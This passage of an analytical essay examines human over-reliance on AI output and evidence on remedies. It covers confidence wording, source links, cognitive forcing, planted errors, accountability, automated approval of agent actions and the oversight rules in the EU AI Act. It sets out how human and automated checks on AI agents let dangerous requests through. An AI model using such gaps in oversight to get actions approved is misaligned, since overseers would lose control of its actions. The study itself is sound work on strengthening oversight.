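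The worked example leads to the same objection. If only 1 of the 100 drafts is wrong and the tool accurately reports this, the first office loses 60 minutes by accepting everything, while checking everything takes 410, so it should stop checking. If the error rate stays the same but the loss from a missed error rises to 1,000 minutes, checking is again the better policy. Workers who have lost the habit of checking may not resume it, and they would then be over-relying on a tool that is rarely wrong and reports its error rate accurately.

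The photograph experiment supports this objection less than it might seem to. People with the calibrated AI still switched to 28% of its wrong answers, but the AI was slightly more accurate than they were, so some of that switching may have been sensible. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) points to another source of error in people's own confidence, which they must compare with the AI's. Even a perfectly calibrated AI can't prevent mistakes by a user who is far too sure or far too unsure of their own answer.

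To test the claim that misaligned AI causes over-trust, we need a standard of alignment that someone can apply before anything goes wrong, such as a limit on calibration error or a minimum resolution. Without one, a defender of the argument could say that the automation in the flight simulation was misaligned because it failed silently and its users needed a warning. But every real system makes some errors without flagging them, so every system would count as misaligned and no case of over-trust could count against the claim. Calling a wrong answer "basic" creates the same difficulty.

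An experiment could then vary signal quality and system accuracy, including error rates as low as those of good office software. If poor signals are the main cause of over-trust, good ones should keep people checking the right cases even when errors are rare. If a long run of success is the main cause, we would expect people to stop looking at even good signals.

For now, the objection rules out the strong claim that misalignment is the cause of over-trust, because over-trust also occurs without it. Misalignment also doesn't always produce bad reliance, since people with quick feedback learned to correct for misstated confidence. The evidence does support the weaker claim that misstated confidence can push people towards misuse or disuse, and that when a system gives no clue to its errors, it can be sensible to accept all its output in one office and reject all of it in another. How much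 of the over-trust and rejection in real workplaces arises this way is unknown, and none of these experiments tested whether misaligned systems tire the people who supervise them.

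## Remedies and how well they have worked in tests

Better signals can't eliminate over-reliance, because people also stop checking systems whose signals are good. Designers and employers have therefore tried to make checks easier, make people think before they accept an answer, give them practice at finding errors, and hold them responsible for the result. Some now use another machine to do part of the checking.

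Almost any of these measures can reduce over-reliance if it makes people reject more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. A useful test therefore has to report how often people accepted right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Confidence scores and admissions of doubt

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), groups of about 100 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. People who saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence score judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. Help from the AI also raised accuracy on the other two tasks, though only slightly for books. The AI's raw confidence scores for the reviews were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them before showing them to participants. No group saw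 the recommendations without the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scores.

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, and small differences in wording strongly affect how often people rely on their answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Reliance differed even between similar phrases, from 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" to 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's".

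Designers can reduce over-reliance as much as they like by making a model sound doubtful, but people will also reject its right answers unless its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Explanations and sources

Bansal and colleagues added explanations to the confidence scores, such as highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI, but found no significant improvement. The explanations generally helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Another version also gave arguments for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

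Links to sources have done better. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants first saw a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time. The last column below averages their accuracy over the right and wrong answers:

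| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so participants with no other help agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points without reducing agreement with right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that benefit.

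Sources also slowed people down, by about half a minute when the answer was wrong, although people opened a link in only 28% of cases. The links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages, where a reader could find out that the model was wrong. Links to pages that don't exist or don't support the answer would help less, and could even do harm, because some participants treated the mere presence of sources as a sign of credibility.

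The maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggest that an explanation helps when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task unaided. People had to find the right exit from a maze with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve unaided, but not noticeably in smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation, because people still had to trace them through the maze. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue wherever it had passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong exit. The result shows that people will reject an error they can see at a glance, although software that could locate its own mistakes this precisely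 could just withhold the answer.

Under the checking rule, the less effort a check takes, the lower the error rate at which it is worth making. In the earlier example, a $4 check was worth making only if more than about 1.3% of outputs were wrong. Suppose the software links each figure in a draft to the line it came from, which cuts the cost of a check to $1. A check is then worth making if more than about 0.3% of outputs are wrong. A clerk who sensibly skipped checks at a 1% error rate would now have good reason to make them, even if the clerk's attitude hadn't changed.

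### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept the AI's answer. They may have to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared such designs with ordinary explanations. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

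When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Forcing raised the share of right choices from 8% to 27%, but people without AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing removed less than half of the harm done by the wrong advice.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though chance could explain those differences. Across the experiment, people who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong, so a firm that chooses software by user satisfaction may pick a design whose users catch fewer errors.

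Forcing methods do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three of them failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods did worst among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

People who use a language model often have to judge a whole plan or draft instead of a single choice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions. If the task was a letter disputing a plumber's second bill, for example, they might be asked whether the plan assumes that the firm paid the first. Others had to work out what would happen if a step changed, some did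 both exercises, and some did neither.

Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental load. Adding questions about changing a step seemed to bring no further benefit and may even have done harm, although users thought these questions were more helpful than the ones about assumptions. This is another reason not to choose safeguards based on user preference.

A clerk who must choose every budget code before seeing the software's choice saves no time. Deciding before seeing the advice makes more sense for a few important decisions, or for a random sample of ordinary ones, where the clerk's first answers would also show whether the software was changing decisions for the better.

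### Planted errors, training and work without AI

Airports have long used software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. This makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback that real bags seldom provide. In a related laboratory study in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

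An employer could do something similar in the fraud example, where two of the 884 invoices that raised no alarm were fraudulent. Planting 18 fakes among them would raise the share of bad invoices from about 0.2% to 2.2% and let the employer measure how well the clerk checks. If the clerk caught 12 of the 18, the best estimate would be that checking finds two-thirds of such frauds, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere between about 41% and 87%. The estimate will be too high if the fakes are easier to spot than real fraud.

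*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents and giving staff who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. The paper also warns that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance. Staff would then have a reason to practise spotting planted errors, which is not quite the same skill as spotting real ones.

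Training can also let people see the system fail. In an experiment with 24 people, Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that those exposed to rare failures of the aid in a simulated life-support system later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The programmers who reviewed an agent's code for Dissanayake and colleagues also found more silent defects after learning how their first solutions had performed. But training can give a false idea of how often a system fails. A clerk who meets ten errors in 50 practice invoices may expect the software to be wrong 20% of the time when the true figure is 2%, and so waste hours on checks or stop using it.

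Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill needed to check AI output, but there is little evidence that it does. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study kept doing some examinations without AI, so if AI caused the fall in their detection rate, alternating was not enough to prevent it. A clerk who codes by hand one day a month gives up only about 5% of the time the software saves, but whether so little practice would preserve any skill is unknown.

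### Making people answerable for what they accept

Accountability is meant to give the clerk, who does the checking, a stake in the losses that fall on the firm. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The most extensive recent evidence comes from six experiments with 1,370 people in *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026). In one, participants acted as marketing staff and accepted or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was always open. Some participants read that they had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check would do and that the posts could go straight to the client.

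People who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and people with higher scores were more likely to accept the inaccurate posts. Complacency was not significantly related to whether they accepted the two accurate posts, which suggests that the less complacent people judged the posts better rather than just rejecting more of them.

Kunz and Le's summary for practitioners makes a claim that is too strong for their results: that missing accountability, rather than overconfidence in AI, is the "primary driver" of AI complacency. The analyses relied on how accountable people said they felt, not simply on which instructions they had randomly received, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. In the experiment with the posts, accountability and previous experience with AI together explained only about 7% of the variation in complacency. In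 two of the three later experiments that measured both, deference to the AI's supposed expertise was more strongly associated with complacency than a lack of accountability was.

Kunz and Le advise firms to hold staff accountable for outcomes, not just for following procedures. In their final experiment, about a warranty claim, complacent people were more inclined than others to accept wrong output when they expected an employer to judge them on procedure. When they expected to be judged on results, complacency made no clear difference. But at an average level of complacency, the two groups were about equally inclined to accept wrong output, so the experiment doesn't show that judging staff on outcomes would reduce total errors.

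Judging people only on outcomes can also be unfair. Punishing every error would push a clerk who sensibly skips checks into doing ones that aren't worth the effort. One-sided accountability is worse. If only people who disagree with the AI must explain themselves, as in the recruiting team described to Lee and colleagues, everyone has a reason to agree with it. Staff who are asked only about the errors they let through have a reason to reject good output. People need to answer both for accepting bad output and for rejecting good output, and they need enough time to avoid these mistakes. Le and Kunz found that low accountability was most strongly associated with complacency when the task was complicated and people had other urgent work.

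### Getting people to use AI that helps

Remedies for rejection have to give people a reason to use the system. In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. This also made their forecasts more accurate. Tight limits on adjustments keep bad ones from doing much damage while leaving people some control.

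Letting people slightly adjust a model's output works for numbers, such as a sales forecast. A clerk can't slightly adjust a decision to pay or reject an invoice, and a clerk who can overrule the decision may do so when it is right. The remedy increases use of the model but doesn't help anyone find its errors.

Sending fewer alerts is the usual remedy for alert fatigue, but it is hard to remove only the useless ones. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians in New York acted on 12% of repeated reminders that they had already overridden once. Suppressing all the repeats would have spared the clinicians many interruptions, but they would also have lost the reminders they acted on. A hospital could instead hold each repeat until something relevant in the patient's record changed. To test this, it could compare how many patients received the recommended care, as well as how many alerts staff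 overrode.

### Letting software approve routine actions

A firm can also have an automated check approve an agent's routine actions and refer only doubtful ones to a person, as Claude Code now does by default. The main argument for this is that people check these actions badly.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. If a person reviews every request and stops 14% of the dangerous ones, about the rate in Anthropic's test, eight or nine get through. Suppose instead that an automated check first flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the harmless requests. The person then has to review only about 109 requests, of which one in 12 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. If the person stops half of the dangerous ones, five or six still get through, including the one the check missed.

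These figures are invented, apart from the 14%, but they show two ways the old problems return. First, 11 of every 12 alarms the person gets from the automated check are false, which is how alert fatigue starts. Second, the check raises no alarm about the requests it approves, so nobody has a reason to look at them. The person has also become the weaker of the two safeguards. If the firm blocked everything the software flagged, only one dangerous request would get through, but the firm would also block about 100 harmless ones.

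A large advantage of automated checks is that a firm can test them thoroughly. It can plant thousands of dangerous requests without tiring anyone and repeat the test after every update. But the results are only as good as the planted requests, and a check built on a model similar to the agent may fail on the same cases as the agent.

Conklin and colleagues try to address the second problem in their untested design for submarine crews. The software can handle an alert alone, show the operator only the riskiest step in its reasoning, ask for a full review, or refer the case to experts ashore. It also sends the crew a sample of the cases it handles alone. This is meant to reveal mistakes and to keep operators from experiencing the automation as constantly reliable, the condition in which people monitored worst in the 1993 flight simulation.

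*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. People can more easily judge finished work against what they wanted than judge a string of separate commands. This is safe only for changes that someone can undo, so an agent needs permission before it sends a payment or deletes the only copy of a file.

### Article 14 and Green's objection

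The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used to hire and manage workers. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

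The Act originally scheduled these rules to take effect for uses such as hiring on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Knowing that an AI can be wrong is a weak safeguard by itself. Skitka and colleagues tested students who knew their aid could be wrong, and the students still followed most of its wrong instructions. Li and colleagues' warning about an overconfident AI led people to reject more of its right answers.

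Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting the agency or vendor shift blame to the people assigned to oversee it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

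The objection is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a regulator could in principle demand proof, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch. But the article sets no minimum for that share. An employer could satisfy a careless inspector with a trained reviewer, an override button and a warning about automation bias, even if the reviewer approves most dangerous requests.

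### Reducing over-reliance without increasing rejection

Links to good sources passed this test in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, as did pay and immediate feedback in the one by Shaw and Nave. Explanations that are easy to check probably pass it too, since the highlighted routes also improved overall accuracy in the largest mazes. All of these remedies help people find out which answers are wrong or where the AI tends to fail, whereas a general warning only makes people warier.

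Cognitive forcing seems to improve people's choices when the AI is wrong but worsen them when it is right. In the meal experiment, people chose the right ingredient for 57% of meals with forcing and 56% with ordinary explanations, although they did much better with forcing on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. These averages imply that when the AI was right, they chose correctly on about 67% of meals with forcing and about 72% with ordinary explanations.

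Cognitive forcing thus raised the share of correct decisions by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, forcing helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one for forcing to be worthwhile. These are rough figures from one experiment, and people might respond differently to a more accurate AI, but they suggest reserving cognitive forcing for decisions where accepting a wrong answer would be very harmful.

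Feedback has the best results of any remedy here but is the hardest to provide in an office, where people often discover mistakes late. Employers could plant errors in the AI's output and tell staff within seconds whether they caught them. To test this, an employer would have to count the good output that staff reject as well as the planted errors they catch.
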